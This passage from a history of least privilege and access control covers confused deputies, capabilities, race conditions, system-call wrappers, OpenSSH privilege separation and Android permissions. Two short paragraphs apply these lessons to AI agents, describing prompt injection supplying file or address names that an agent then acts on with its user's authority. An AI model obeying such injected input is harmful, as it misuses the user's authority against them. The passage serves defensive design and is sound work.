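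Companies often write one file of sudo rules for all their machines, and a rule might give a developer full control of a test server but none of the production server. Sudo had an option for viewing one's rules on another machine. Mirch (2025), in *Sudo host option elevation of privilege*, found that sudo also accepted this option when running commands, and then applied the other machine's rules. The developer could therefore become root on the production server. The sudo flaws of 2025, including this one, did not involve memory errors. The manual said that the option worked only for viewing rules, and the fix limited it to that use. Mirch writes that the flaw went unnoticed for over 12 years, but the option first appeared in September 2013, slightly less than 12 years before he disclosed the flaw.

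The last flaw came from a change in how sudo handled commands that run inside a directory the user selects. Sudo began looking up files in that directory while still checking whether the command was allowed, so a user could put a configuration file there that sudo trusted. Sudo's maintainer, Todd Miller, reversed the change and said in his notice *CVE-2025-32463* (2025) that he would eventually remove the feature, which was error-prone and apparently little used.

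Five prominent cases can't show how common such errors are. But several mistakes remained in sudo and polkit for about a decade, even though both are widely installed security tools with public source code.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Each of those flaws came from faulty code that someone could fix. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure that was harder to blame on the code. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix did.

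Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could give it the name of a file for debugging output. The staff later changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file that was also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its directory.

Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system let it because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The compiler then overwrote the billing records.

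Hardy considered several checks the compiler might have made, and rejected them all. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse every file in SYSX either, because some users were entitled to write there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. A rule protecting only the billing file would have missed other sensitive files and needed an update whenever someone added a new one. The code for debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the staff granted the license. To foresee this, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

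Changing the operating system's rules didn't work well either. Each new clause that let programs open more files created security holes in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke programs people relied on. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It needed the user's authority to write the debugging file and its own license to write the statistics. When it opened a file, it could not specify which of the two to use. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Its authority was ambient, meaning it applied to whatever the program did.

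Tymshare added a "switch hats" system call that let the compiler choose one authority before opening a file. If it chose the user's, the request to open the billing file would fail. A Unix setuid program can do the same by switching its effective ID to its caller's before opening a file that the caller named, but the programmer has to remember to switch every time. Tymshare also soon had applications that needed more than two authorities, and kinds of authority unrelated to files. Hardy reports that there was no obvious way to extend the call to these cases, and that the changes affected many parts of the system.

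### How a capability prevents the error

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, which joins the name of a resource to the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would work like this:

1. The staff give the compiler a capability to the statistics file when they install it. They do not give it a license for the whole directory.
2. The user gives the compiler a capability to the file that should receive the debugging output. A user who may not write to the billing file has no such capability to give.
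3. The compiler writes statistics using the capability from the staff, and debugging output using the capability from the user.

The compiler specifies which authority to use for each write, so the operating system no longer has to infer it. Only users who could already overwrite the billing file themselves can direct debugging output into it.

Unix can do something similar. When a user tells the shell to send a program's output to a file, the shell opens the file with the user's authority and passes the program a file descriptor. Even a setuid-root program then writes that output only to a file the user was allowed to open. The problem arises when the user passes a file name instead and the privileged program opens the file with its own authority.

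In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026), a thread on a capabilities mailing list, Alan Karp argues that people often misunderstand Hardy's point by assuming that the deputy has a bug and suggesting that its inputs be checked or its privileges reduced. He defines a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else," and denies that least privilege has anything to do with the problem. His denial is too strong, because a license for only the statistics file would have protected the billing records. But as Hardy noted, a user could still have named the statistics file and ruined it, so least privilege would have limited the damage without removing the confusion.

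Karp also objects to having the deputy check its caller's permissions, because in some settings, such as health care, the deputy may have no legal right to know them. A capability avoids this problem because the caller proves it has permission by handing over the capability.

### Why most systems kept access lists

Hardy wanted the whole operating system to be built on capabilities, as KeyKOS was. His company sold KeyKOS, so he had a commercial interest in reporting that the company's capability systems ran fast and were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists. Unix, Windows and their successors nevertheless kept access lists.

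One reason is that access lists make some administrative tasks easy. An administrator can see who may read a file by looking at its list, and can shut someone out by deleting an entry. In a simple capability system, copies of a capability may be spread among many programs, and no single list shows where they are. Saltzer and Schroeder had discussed these difficulties in 1975. Designers can solve part of the problem by handing out capabilities that work through an intermediary, which the owner can later disable, but they have to plan for this in advance.

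Existing software was another obstacle, because Unix programs expect to open files by name at any moment, and programmers would have had to rewrite most of them for a system without ambient authority. Shapiro, the critic of Multics's eight rings, adds in the 2026 thread that most software developers, and even most security specialists, do not understand ambient authority. That may help explain why few customers demanded an alternative, although his claim is one advocate's impression.

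Mainstream systems also use capabilities more than the debate suggests. They check an access list when a program opens a file, then give the program a file descriptor, which acts as a capability. Capsicum, which Robert Watson and colleagues presented in 2010, builds on this for FreeBSD. A program can enter "capability mode", which it can't leave. The kernel then refuses requests that rely on system-wide names, such as full file paths, so the program has to use descriptors it already holds or receives from another program. Each descriptor can also be limited to certain rights, such as reading but not writing.

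Programs that never enter capability mode work as before, so FreeBSD could keep its existing software. But developers who want the protection have to find everything a program will need and open it in advance. For example, tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic, can open its source of traffic and then enter capability mode before interpreting untrusted packets. When Capsicum's designers first tried this, tcpdump could no longer look up the names of other computers, because the library code for that needed to open files after tcpdump had entered capability mode.

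Hardy had warned that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms suffered more from the drawbacks of both than they gained. Capsicum largely avoids this problem within a single program because capability mode removes the ambient authority to open things by name. But it protects only the programs that developers have adapted, so Hardy's argument for building the whole system on capabilities still has some merit.

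### What capabilities leave unsolved

Hardy's example is simpler than a real compiler. Source files usually refer to other source files by name, and Karp asks how Hardy's compiler got permission to read its input. Another participant, Matt Rice, answers that Hardy probably left this out to keep the story simple, and that names matter more for compilers than for most programs. The user could give the compiler a capability to a directory and let it look up names only there. But if a developer gives the compiler capabilities to many people's files and lets it pick one by a name that the user supplies, it has the same confused deputy problem as before, even though every access uses a capability.

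A capability also can't ensure that a program uses a right well. The compiler could fill the user's debugging file with nonsense, or a bug could make it use the capability for the statistics file to write debugging output. A program allowed to read a private letter and to send data over a network can send out the letter. In each case the program holds the rights it uses, so preventing the harm requires some control over what the program does with the data, or a program that someone has good reason to trust.

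An agent that can apply all its user's authority to any file or address named in its input is therefore likely to repeat the compiler's mistake. Prompt injection is one way for a stranger to supply the name. Giving the agent separate rights for each task should prevent many such errors, but not those where it misuses a right the task requires.

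## 1996 to 2007: races, system-call wrappers and split programs

In a check-to-use race, something changes after a program checks it and before the program uses it. The temporary file that Bishop warned about in 1987 and the pointer that the Multics supervisor followed twice are both examples. Researchers had described these races in two reports in the 1970s, but they kept appearing in privileged programs and later in the security tools meant to contain those programs. Some designers responded by moving checks into the kernel, and others split programs so that less of their code held privilege.

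### Checking a name, then opening it

Bishop and Dilger's *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996) gives the example of a setuid-root program that saves data in a file the user names. The program should write only where the user could, but it runs as root, which can open any file. It therefore calls access() first to check whether the user's own permissions allow writing to the file, and if they do, it calls open(). Both calls work correctly, but the user can run a second program that acts between them.

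| Step | Who acts | What happens | File behind the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setuid program | Checks that the user may write to /tmp/X | The user's own file |
| 2 | User's second program | Gives the name /tmp/X to the password file | The password file |
| 3 | Setuid program | Opens /tmp/X with root's authority | The password file |
| 4 | Setuid program | Writes the user's data | The password file |

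Several versions of xterm, a program that provides a terminal window, had this flaw when they logged a session to a file.

Two conditions make the race possible. The program must leave a gap between two calls that depend on the same name, and an attacker must be able to change what the name refers to during the gap. The kernel finds a file by going through each directory in its path, so the attacker needs to change only one part of the path. Bishop and Dilger write this as

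w(d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(d₁) ∨ w(d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(dₙ) ∨ w(f)

where w is true if an untrusted user can change that item during the gap, d₁ to dₙ are the directories, f is the file and ∨ means "or". A single directory that outsiders can rearrange makes every name beneath it unreliable.

File descriptors avoid this problem because they don't depend on the name. The fix is to look up the name once, then check and use the object that the lookup found. Sendmail 8.6.10 read a mail file's permission settings by name and later reapplied them by name. Someone who swapped the file in between could make the machine's password hashes readable to others. After Bishop and Dilger reported this, version 8.7 applied the settings to the file it already had open, on systems that had a call to do so.

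Bishop and Dilger had found the flaw with a tool that searched source code for pairs of calls using the same file name. It flagged 24 gaps in Sendmail, and they checked these by hand and found that 5 were real. The tool missed any case where the program kept the same name in two variables. A better tool would catch more, but they showed that no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it contains such a race.

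### A monitor around the kernel

By 1996 web browsers were passing downloaded documents to helper programs not designed to handle hostile documents. One was Ghostscript, which displays PostScript files and had more than 60,000 lines of code. PostScript is a full programming language, and older versions of Ghostscript let a document read and change the user's files. MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025) compares the situation to opening a PDF in Acrobat.

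Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996), in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, reasoned that a program can do little harm if its system calls are restricted. Their tool, Janus, used a debugging feature in the Solaris operating system that lets one process watch and stop another's calls. Janus always allowed read() and write(), because a helper could use them only on files it had already opened, and it checked each open() against a list of permitted paths. It refused any call that no rule allowed.

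Goldberg and colleagues chose not to change the kernel, so users could install Janus without an administrator's help. This also meant that a mistake in Janus could not weaken the existing protections, and they wrote that "security cannot decrease" even in the worst case.

This technique is system-call interposition, and tools that use it are often called wrappers. Seven years later, *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) described what had gone wrong in several versions of Janus. By then Janus had a small kernel module and a separate process that made the decisions. When a program called open(), the module suspended it and sent the details to the Janus process, which checked the policy and replied. The module either let the kernel carry out the call or returned an error to the program.

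Some mistakes came from duplicating information that the kernel already had. One policy let a web server receive connections on port 80 by TCP but not by UDP, another way of sending data over a network. Janus recorded the type of each socket (an endpoint for network traffic) when the server created it, and relied on that record later. But Unix lets a program copy one descriptor, the number it uses to refer to a socket, over another, and Janus did not track this. A UDP socket could therefore take over a number that Janus had recorded as TCP. Experienced Unix programmers wrote the code and several other people looked it over, but no one noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. Garfinkel's solution was to get the socket's type from the kernel.

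Janus also used its own code to determine which file a path referred to. This code was sometimes wrong, partly because the same path can refer to different files for different processes. Calling the kernel's routine instead solved the problem and removed several hundred lines of code.

Other mistakes came from overlooking indirect ways to reach a resource. A program that is forbidden to open files can still create one by crashing, if the system saves a copy of its memory. Processes can also send each other descriptors for files and connections they have already opened. Suppose one sandboxed program can read secrets but not use the network, and another can do the reverse. If they can pass descriptors, they can leak the secrets together, although each obeys its own policy on opening files and connections.

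The Janus developers also tried to prevent races by banning risky operations. Their main concern was symbolic links, files that redirect a program to another path. They considered three bans:

1. Programs could not create links to restricted files. This left links that already existed.
2. Programs could not create or rename any link. But they could still rename a directory that contained one.
3. Programs could not open a file through a link. The kernel option for this checked only the last part of the path, so a link earlier in the path still worked.

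Each ban left some part of the path open to change, which is enough for a race by Bishop and Dilger's formula.

Refusing a call could create a security hole. Many servers start as root and then call setuid() to give up that authority. If a wrapper refuses the call and the server ignores the error, the server keeps running as root. After a casual look, Garfinkel found several common FreeBSD servers that ignored the error. He advised allowing all calls that reduce privilege, or stopping the program entirely. Goldberg and colleagues' assurance that security could not decrease was reasonable for document viewers, which have no special privilege to give up, but not for servers like these.

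### Two copies of the same argument

Robert Watson, one of Capsicum's designers, tested how easily an attacker could defeat wrappers. In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), he observed that wrappers seem to meet Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, since they run with the kernel's protection, intercept every call, and are fairly small. But a program that calls open() passes the address of the file name, so the wrapper copies the name from the program's memory to inspect it, and the kernel later copies it again to open the file. Another process or thread that shares this memory can change the name between the two copies.

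File names, network addresses and command lines were vulnerable, but plain numbers were not, because the wrapper and the kernel used the same copy of them.

Watson defeated all three wrapper systems he attacked. In GSWTK, a toolkit for several Unix systems, he tried the attack on some of the 23 supplied wrappers, inspected the others, and found at least one flaw in 16. Those without flaws included one that only counted calls and one that refused all privileged operations, neither of which needed to read the program's memory. In Systrace, which came with OpenBSD and NetBSD, he got around a restriction on network addresses meant to bind even programs running as root. He also defeated a trial sudo feature that used Systrace to log commands, so that the log showed different commands from those that ran. The third system, CerbNG, also logged false commands.

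The gap between the two copies was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles in GSWTK, or a few millionths of a second on Watson's machine. In the sudo case it was more than 430,000 cycles. Watson's attacks succeeded every time in all three systems, so making a wrapper faster would not have protected it.

Developers had already tried to close the gap. CerbNG made the memory holding the arguments read-only during a call, but this could disrupt legitimate programs that kept other data nearby, and Watson found holes in the protection. Systrace moved the arguments to a reserved area of the process's memory, but threads of the same process share that area. Janus copied them into kernel memory. Garfinkel considered this safe, but it needed special code for individual calls and did not stop files from being renamed. Watson thought it sounder to deliver all of a call's arguments to the kernel at once,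 so that the wrapper and kernel worked from one copy, or to build the checks into the kernel.

Problems with monitoring calls from outside continued. In *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs*, Dileo (2021) described mistakes he often found when auditing Linux tracing tools, and recommended a forthcoming talk on race conditions in such tools.

### Moving the checks inside Linux

Linux's developers had already chosen to put checks in the kernel. The US National Security Agency had presented SELinux to them, but other groups had competing systems, so Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, wanted a general framework that could support different ones. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002) describe the resulting framework in *Linux Security Modules*. They rejected checks at the system-call boundary because these were open to races, could require duplicating kernel code and might lack the information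 needed for a decision.

They instead placed hooks inside the kernel, just before it accesses an object. When a program calls open(), the kernel first looks up the name and finds the file's inode, its internal record of the file. After its usual error and permission checks, the kernel calls the hook, which passes the inode to a security module. If the module approves, the kernel accesses that same inode. As with Bishop and Dilger's repair, changing the file's name after the lookup no longer helps an attacker.

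The location of a hook also determines what information the module receives. Linux had a general routine for checking permissions, but a hook there would not have received the name of a new directory or any indication that the program was trying to create one. Wright and colleagues therefore put a hook in the code that creates directories, where both were available.

Most hooks can only add restrictions. If the kernel's ordinary checks refuse an action, the kernel usually doesn't consult the module. The main exception is support for Linux capabilities, which can override some ordinary refusals. Restricting hooks in this way limits the harm from a policy that is too generous, but not from a programming error in the module, which runs inside the kernel. Goldberg and colleagues had avoided kernel changes partly because of this danger. The framework also can't control an operation that has no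 hook. Watson added that checks inside the kernel can still have races, although they can use the kernel's own locks to prevent an object from changing during a check.

### OpenSSH as two programs

A check in the kernel usually can't detect whether the person using a login server has entered the right password. The server acts for many users, so a policy imposed from outside must allow whatever any of them may do. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) addressed this by splitting the server in OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a machine over a network. The server had kept root's authority throughout each connection because it needed to create terminals and sign messages with the machine's secret key, so a bug anywhere in its code could give an attacker control of the machine.

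In the new design, each connection has a privileged monitor and an unprivileged worker that handles all network traffic. Until the user logs in, the worker runs under an otherwise unused user ID and has access only to an empty directory. To perform a privileged operation, it must send a request to the monitor, which accepts only a few types of request at each stage.

| Stage | What the worker may request |
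|---|---|
| Setting up encryption | Values for the key exchange and a signature, once each |
| Identifying the user | Whether the account exists and may log in |
| Logging in | Whether a password or key is valid |
| After login | Help with renewing encryption keys, and a terminal |

If the worker makes a request that the current stage doesn't allow, the monitor shuts down. The worker can get a signature but never the secret key. It also can't report that a login succeeded, because the monitor checks the password itself.

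After login, the worker needs the user's rights, but Unix does not let an unprivileged process switch to another user's ID. The worker therefore passes its encryption keys and unfinished data to the monitor and exits, and the monitor starts a new worker under the user's ID. When this worker needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and sends it the file descriptor, which acts as a capability for that terminal alone.

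Provos and colleagues counted the lines of privileged and unprivileged code, including the outside libraries that OpenSSH used. About 68 percent (17,589 lines) ran without privilege, and 32 percent (8,391) ran with it. About 75 percent of OpenSSH's own code ran without privilege. They changed only about 950 of 44,000 existing lines, though they also added about 3,000. The average login time rose by at most about a hundredth of a second.

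From these counts they estimated that two thirds of future bugs would not give an attacker extra privilege. The estimate, which they called a "back of the envelope" analysis, assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. The code that interprets network data may well have more than its share of bugs, and the benefit would then be larger.

They also examined five flaws that could have let an attacker become root. Three required no login and were in the code for processing network packets, the code for one login method, and zlib, an outside compression library. With the split design, an attacker who exploited these three would have controlled only the unprivileged worker. The other two required a login and would have given the attacker only the rights they already had. The team had not known about some of these flaws when they designed the split, so they had not simply tailored it to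 past bugs. Even a perfect audit of OpenSSH's own code would have missed the zlib flaw.

The worker could still attack the monitor with malformed requests, so the monitor's code needed careful review. The worker could also use up the machine's resources or connect to other computers that trusted the machine's network address. Provos and colleagues suggested restricting the worker further with a tool such as Systrace, which Provos had written. OpenBSD later said in a presentation that Systrace had "only one success story", the sandbox for OpenSSH's pre-login worker. It listed check-to-use races among Systrace's problems and said the tool was hard to use well. OpenSSH eventually made privilege separation mandatory.

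### The argument from qmail

In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He began writing qmail, a mail server, in 1995 because he was tired of Sendmail's security holes. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. By his account, no one had qualified ten years later, and he raised the offer to $1,000.

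Bernstein recommended reducing the number of bugs, the amount of code, and the amount of trusted code, meaning code whose bugs could violate the user's security requirements. Taking privileges away from a program doesn't necessarily make it untrusted in this sense. His example was a Netscape helper program that looked up internet addresses. Janus could keep the helper away from the user's files, but an attacker who took over the helper could still falsify every later lookup and redirect the user's web connections, so the bug that allowed the takeover still needed fixing.

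Bernstein applied the same criticism to his own work. Qmail ran as several programs under separate accounts, which its manual had presented as a security benefit. But a bug in the program that sent mail to other sites would still have let an attacker steal or alter everyone's outgoing mail. He concluded that he had not made any of qmail's code untrusted, and that its security record came from having few bugs.

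Bernstein had reduced bugs partly by reusing what the operating system already did. Sendmail used its own code to check whether a user could read a file of delivery instructions, and that code had contained several bugs. Qmail started its delivery program under the recipient's user ID, so the kernel did the check. Garfinkel had drawn the same lesson from Janus. By Bernstein's measure, the last version of qmail was a little over half the size of the Sendmail release from the same period.

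Bernstein still supported strict sandboxes for some programs. A program that converts a JPEG image to another format needs only to read the image and write the result. An attacker who takes control of the program with a malicious image can choose the resulting picture, but anyone who supplies an image can do that anyway. Bernstein thought such a sandbox would take less work and be more reliable than trying to remove every bug.

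OpenSSH's worker comes close to meeting this standard before login. It handles one person's connection, so someone who takes it over gains little beyond control of their own login attempt and the network access that Provos and colleagues acknowledged. Bernstein's objection applies much more strongly to a program that handles many people's data, because an attacker who takes it over can harm all of them without any special privilege.

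The record Bernstein relied on is also less convincing than it seemed in 2007. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, objected that Bernstein compared qmail only with Sendmail and ignored other mail servers such as Postfix and Exim. Postfix would have been an especially useful comparison because it also divides its work among separate processes.

In 2005 Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in qmail. According to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport agent allows RCE* (2020), Bernstein replied that no one could exploit them in a default installation. His 2007 paper explained that an overflow Guninski had found was harmless because the standard configuration limited the available memory. The flaws remained unfixed, and in *15 years later* (2020) the security firm Qualys announced that it had exploited one remotely in a default installation.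 Qualys reported that Bernstein blamed the operating system's startup scripts instead of qmail. Even if he was right, qmail's safety depended on a memory limit that its own code did not enforce.

Bernstein's criticism of least privilege is persuasive when a program's remaining privileges are enough to do the harm. The qmail flaw is a reason not to rely on careful programming alone, since even an unusually careful programmer can misjudge which bugs are harmless.

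An agent permission layer is likely to fail if it approves a name or a copy of a tool call and the tool later acts on something else. Splitting an agent should help most when the part that reads untrusted material can make only a few requests, none of which is enough to cause serious harm.

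## 1999 to 2015: finer permissions and consent prompts

The OpenSSH developers split their server by hand, which took detailed knowledge of that program. Operating system designers also tried two more general ways to apply least privilege. They divided authority into smaller units, so that a program could receive a few instead of all of them, and they asked users to decide which programs should get which units.

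### Dividing root's power

In 1999, Linux 2.2 introduced Linux capabilities, the units of root's power involved in the first Sendmail flaw. They share little with Hardy's capabilities except the name, because a Linux capability does not refer to a particular resource. CAP_KILL, for example, lets a program send signals to any process on the machine, including the signal that ends it.

An administrator can attach Linux capabilities to a program's file as a narrower substitute for the setuid bit. Linux Journal's *Making Root Unprivileged* gives the example of ping, which tests whether another computer responds. Ping is usually setuid to root, but it needs only CAP_NET_RAW, the right to build its own network packets. Serge Hallyn, who maintains Linux capabilities, points out that a program loses its capabilities when it starts another program. Unlike players of Bishop's setuid games, an attacker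 who makes the program start a shell therefore doesn't automatically get a root shell.

Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, showed how uneven the division of root's privileges had become. Linux 3.2 had 36 capabilities, and its source code used them in 1,167 places. CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad capability for system administration, accounted for 451 of those uses. Kerrisk called it "the new root" because a program that holds it has several ways to obtain all the others. It is also the capability a privileged program is most likely to need, because so many operations require it.

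Kerrisk then removed device drivers and code for less common processors, which might have inflated the count. The share without them was 30 percent, compared with 16 percent in Linux 2.2. In a 2019 update on LWN, the Linux news site that published his article, he reported that the share across the whole kernel had risen from 38 percent to just over 45 percent.

Kerrisk blamed the way people develop Linux. Developers who add a privileged feature have to pick a Linux capability for it, with little guidance and nobody coordinating the choices. When they are unsure, they pick the capability named for administration because they know administrators will use the feature. Creating a new capability for every feature would leave administrators with too many to manage. A reader replied to Kerrisk that using a narrower existing capability has a different risk, because programs that already hold it would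 gain the new power without anyone deciding to grant it.

Kerrisk proposed moving some of CAP_SYS_ADMIN's powers into other capabilities, while letting programs that already held it keep working. Linux has done this more than once. For example, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities* page, version 5.8 added CAP_PERFMON to separate performance monitoring from the "overloaded" CAP_SYS_ADMIN. A new program can now request fewer powers, but any program that still holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN is as powerful as before.

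Attackers can also use many of the smaller units to gain full control. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, reviewed the 35 Linux capabilities that existed at the time. According to LWN's *Spengler*, he found that 20 of them could let an attacker become root through a flawed program, though a quote from him on Dailydave, a security mailing list, puts the count at 18. Although some of the routes depended on how a machine was set up, replacing setuid root with one of these capabilities may do little to stop a skilled attacker. It can still prevent accidents, such as a program overwriting a file its author never meant it to touch.

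### Rules that few people could write

SELinux divides authority much more finely. It labels every process and file and refuses any access that no rule allows. *CASPR* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that lets processes labelled passwd_t read, write and create files labelled passwd_file_t. Although passwd runs as root, an attacker who exploits a bug in it still can't access files with other labels unless another rule allows it.

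*SELinux Example Policy* (Jaeger, Sailer and Zhang, 2003) counted over 50,000 statements in the policy that the SELinux community had written for Linux 2.4.19. These granted about 100,000 permissions to more than 700 process types. Each site was supposed to adapt the policy to its own needs, but the researchers thought it was too large and complex for typical administrators. They also warned that policies that are secure separately can be insecure in combination. Red Hat offered a simpler "targeted" policy, but even that had more than 20,000 lines, according to its guide, *Tools for Manipulating and Analyzing SELinux*.

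The community's way of testing policies also made them likely to grant too much. People ran each program under a proposed policy and looked for problems. SELinux reports every access it refuses, so they soon noticed missing permissions, but nothing alerted them to unnecessary ones. Jaeger and colleagues built a tool that compared the policy with explicit security goals, and used it to propose a trusted computing base of 30 process types, which gave administrators a much smaller set of programs to protect first.

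SELinux still takes a lot of work to configure. Xiao and colleagues write that a policy has about 100,000 rules and that people configure most policies by hand. An administrator who moves a web server to a different port, or puts its pages in an unusual folder, may find that SELinux stops it from working. Their tool recommends rules automatically, with an average accuracy of about 92 percent, so an expert still has to check the results.

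Other designers tried to make the rules easier to write. *Empowering end users to confine their own applications* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011) compared SELinux with AppArmor, which identifies files by path instead of label, and with FBAC-LSM, which bases its rules on what a program is for. InternetNews' *AppArmor more user friendly than SELinux?* reports that the 39 participants generally found AppArmor easier than SELinux. FBAC-LSM did best, and Schreuders, who designed it, reports that its policies exposed users to significantly less risk without stopping programs from working.

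SELinux's supporters argued that its developers never expected ordinary users to write policy. They also said that the complexity was in Linux itself, and that easier tools only hid it until a program needed an unusual privilege. Android partly supports their case. Google writes the basic SELinux policy for Android, and most phone owners never see it. But Google's developers have recorded more than 13,000 changes to the policy, and phone makers add many rules of their own.

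### What Android apps asked for

Android runs each app under its own user ID, so by default an app can reach only its own files. To use the camera, send text messages or do most other sensitive things, an app needs a separate permission. Android 2.2 had 134 such permissions. Developers listed the ones they wanted in a file that came with the app, and Android showed the user the list before installing the app.

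In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues examined whether developers requested only the permissions their apps needed. Apps use the phone by calling functions known as methods, and Android's documentation gave the required permissions for only 78 of them. To find out which permissions each method required, the researchers modified Android to log every permission check and ran automatically generated tests that called as many methods as possible. They corrected failed tests by hand.

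The tests covered 85 percent of the methods and found 1,259 that checked permissions. The documentation was wrong about 6 of the 78 methods it listed. One entry named a permission that did not exist, and 5 of the 900 apps the researchers later analyzed requested it.

Their tool, Stowaway, then identified which methods an app could call and which permissions those calls needed, and flagged any app that requested more. The researchers studied 940 apps and checked 40 of them by hand. Stowaway had flagged 18 of the 40, and 17 of those had unnecessary permissions. It flagged 323 of the other 900, or 36 percent. The share flagged was 33 percent among the 795 apps whose code it could fully analyze, and about 30 percent after the researchers allowed for false alarms.

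More than half of the flagged apps had only one unnecessary permission, and 94 percent had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues found several common causes and concluded that most developers were trying to follow least privilege but misunderstood the system.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Similar names | Requesting permissions for both network status and Wi-Fi status when the app needs only one |
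| Another app does the work | Requesting the camera permission but opening the phone's own camera app to take the picture |
| Related methods | Requesting permission to change settings when the app only reads them |
| Bad advice | Copying a message-board answer that names the wrong permission |
| Leftovers | Keeping permissions from testing or from older versions of Android |

Developers also had a reason to request too many permissions on purpose, because Android would not automatically install an app update that needed more.

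Stowaway defined unnecessary permissions narrowly. An app that contacted a single website had to request access to the whole internet, and Stowaway counted that permission as necessary. The results therefore show how many developers requested the wrong permissions, but not how much less authority apps would have needed if Android had offered narrower permissions.

### Borrowing another app's permission

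An app without a permission could sometimes get around the restriction by asking an app that had it to act on its behalf. Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) describe this in *Permission Re-Delegation* as a form of the confused deputy problem in which the deputy's authority comes from a permission the user granted. The user approved the deputy's use of the permission, but not its use for the app making the request.

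The researchers surveyed 872 apps, including the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2. They found that 320 (37 percent) held significant permissions and had a part that other apps could contact without the user seeing. These apps were at risk but not necessarily flawed. For the 11 core apps at risk, the researchers searched the code for paths from an outside request to a protected operation, then tested the paths they found. They found 15 flaws across five of the apps. The Settings app, for example, turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when its own buttons sent it a message, but it accepted the same message from any app. Google's Android team fixed several of the flaws.

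The researchers didn't want to rely on developers to prevent these flaws, since a flaw in a deputy does not harm the deputy itself. They proposed that the operating system reduce an app's permissions whenever it receives a request:

deputy's permissions for the request = deputy's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

Suppose the deputy can send text messages and read the phone's location, while the requester can read the location and use the camera. While handling the request, the deputy can only read the location. Multics applied the same principle by using the less privileged of two rings, but Android's permissions have no single order from least to most powerful, so the system has to keep only those that both apps hold. It would normally start a separate copy of the deputy for the request, so that the copy the user was working with kept its permissions.

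A version of Android with this change stopped all the attacks the researchers had built, but an app that opened the phone's camera app would now need the camera permission itself. In the Stowaway study, 81 percent of the apps with an unnecessary camera permission had sent a request to the camera app, so the change would have required a permission that developers were often adding by mistake. Felt and colleagues suggested asking the user to approve such requests instead.

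They also chose not to reduce an app's permissions when it received a reply, because doing so would have stopped too many apps from working. A less privileged app could therefore still mislead a privileged one with its reply.

### Asking the user

Microsoft introduced User Account Control with Windows Vista. Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* describes it as an attempt to let more people work without administrator rights, since doing so on earlier versions of Windows had ranged from "painful to useless". Even when an administrator is logged in, most programs run with ordinary rights. If a program needs more, Windows prompts the user for approval.

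Researchers observed and interviewed 45 users of Windows Vista and Windows 7 and found that 69 percent did not use the consent prompts correctly. All 45 used administrator accounts, so under the default settings they could give a program full control of the machine with one click. Users with ordinary accounts would have had to enter an administrator's password.

Android asked before installation instead. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed and observed another 25 in person. In the survey, 17 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the second study, the researchers watched people install an app without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 24 whose attention they could assess, 4 (also 17 percent) looked at the permissions, 10 knew about the permissions screen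 but did not look at it, and 10 had never noticed it. The exact match is partly luck, since 4 out of 24 is consistent with a true figure anywhere from 5 to 37 percent, but both studies suggest that most people did not look.

People also had trouble understanding the permissions. The survey asked each person what three randomly chosen permissions allowed an app to do. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions, or 3 percent, got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, though about half of all answers included at least one correct choice. Even the researchers misjudged one question, because they found out only later that any app could view or change the user's photos without a permission.

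Android's wording caused some of the errors. It displayed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought the permission allowed credit card charges as knew it allowed calls. Working out what an app could not do was even harder. When the researchers asked the 25 participants whether an app on their own phone could send text messages, 9 answered correctly, no better than guessing. To know that an app could not send them, participants had to know that Android had a separate permission for text messages and that the app did not have it.

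The screens did help some people. Five of the 25 could describe a specific time they had decided against an app because of its permissions, though two of those five understood permissions very poorly. Six had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Felt and colleagues suggested that a few knowledgeable users could protect the rest by writing reviews, but they did not test this.

### Habituation and the move to later prompts

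People respond less to a signal the more often they see it without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. About 90 percent of Android apps showed a permission warning, and most people who installed one saw nothing bad happen. Of the 10 participants who knew about the permissions but did not look at them, three said they had looked at them in the past. Another had worried about apps that requested her location, but stopped worrying because so many apps did. These are a few people's recollections, so they can't show how much inattention came from habituation and how much from confusing screens.

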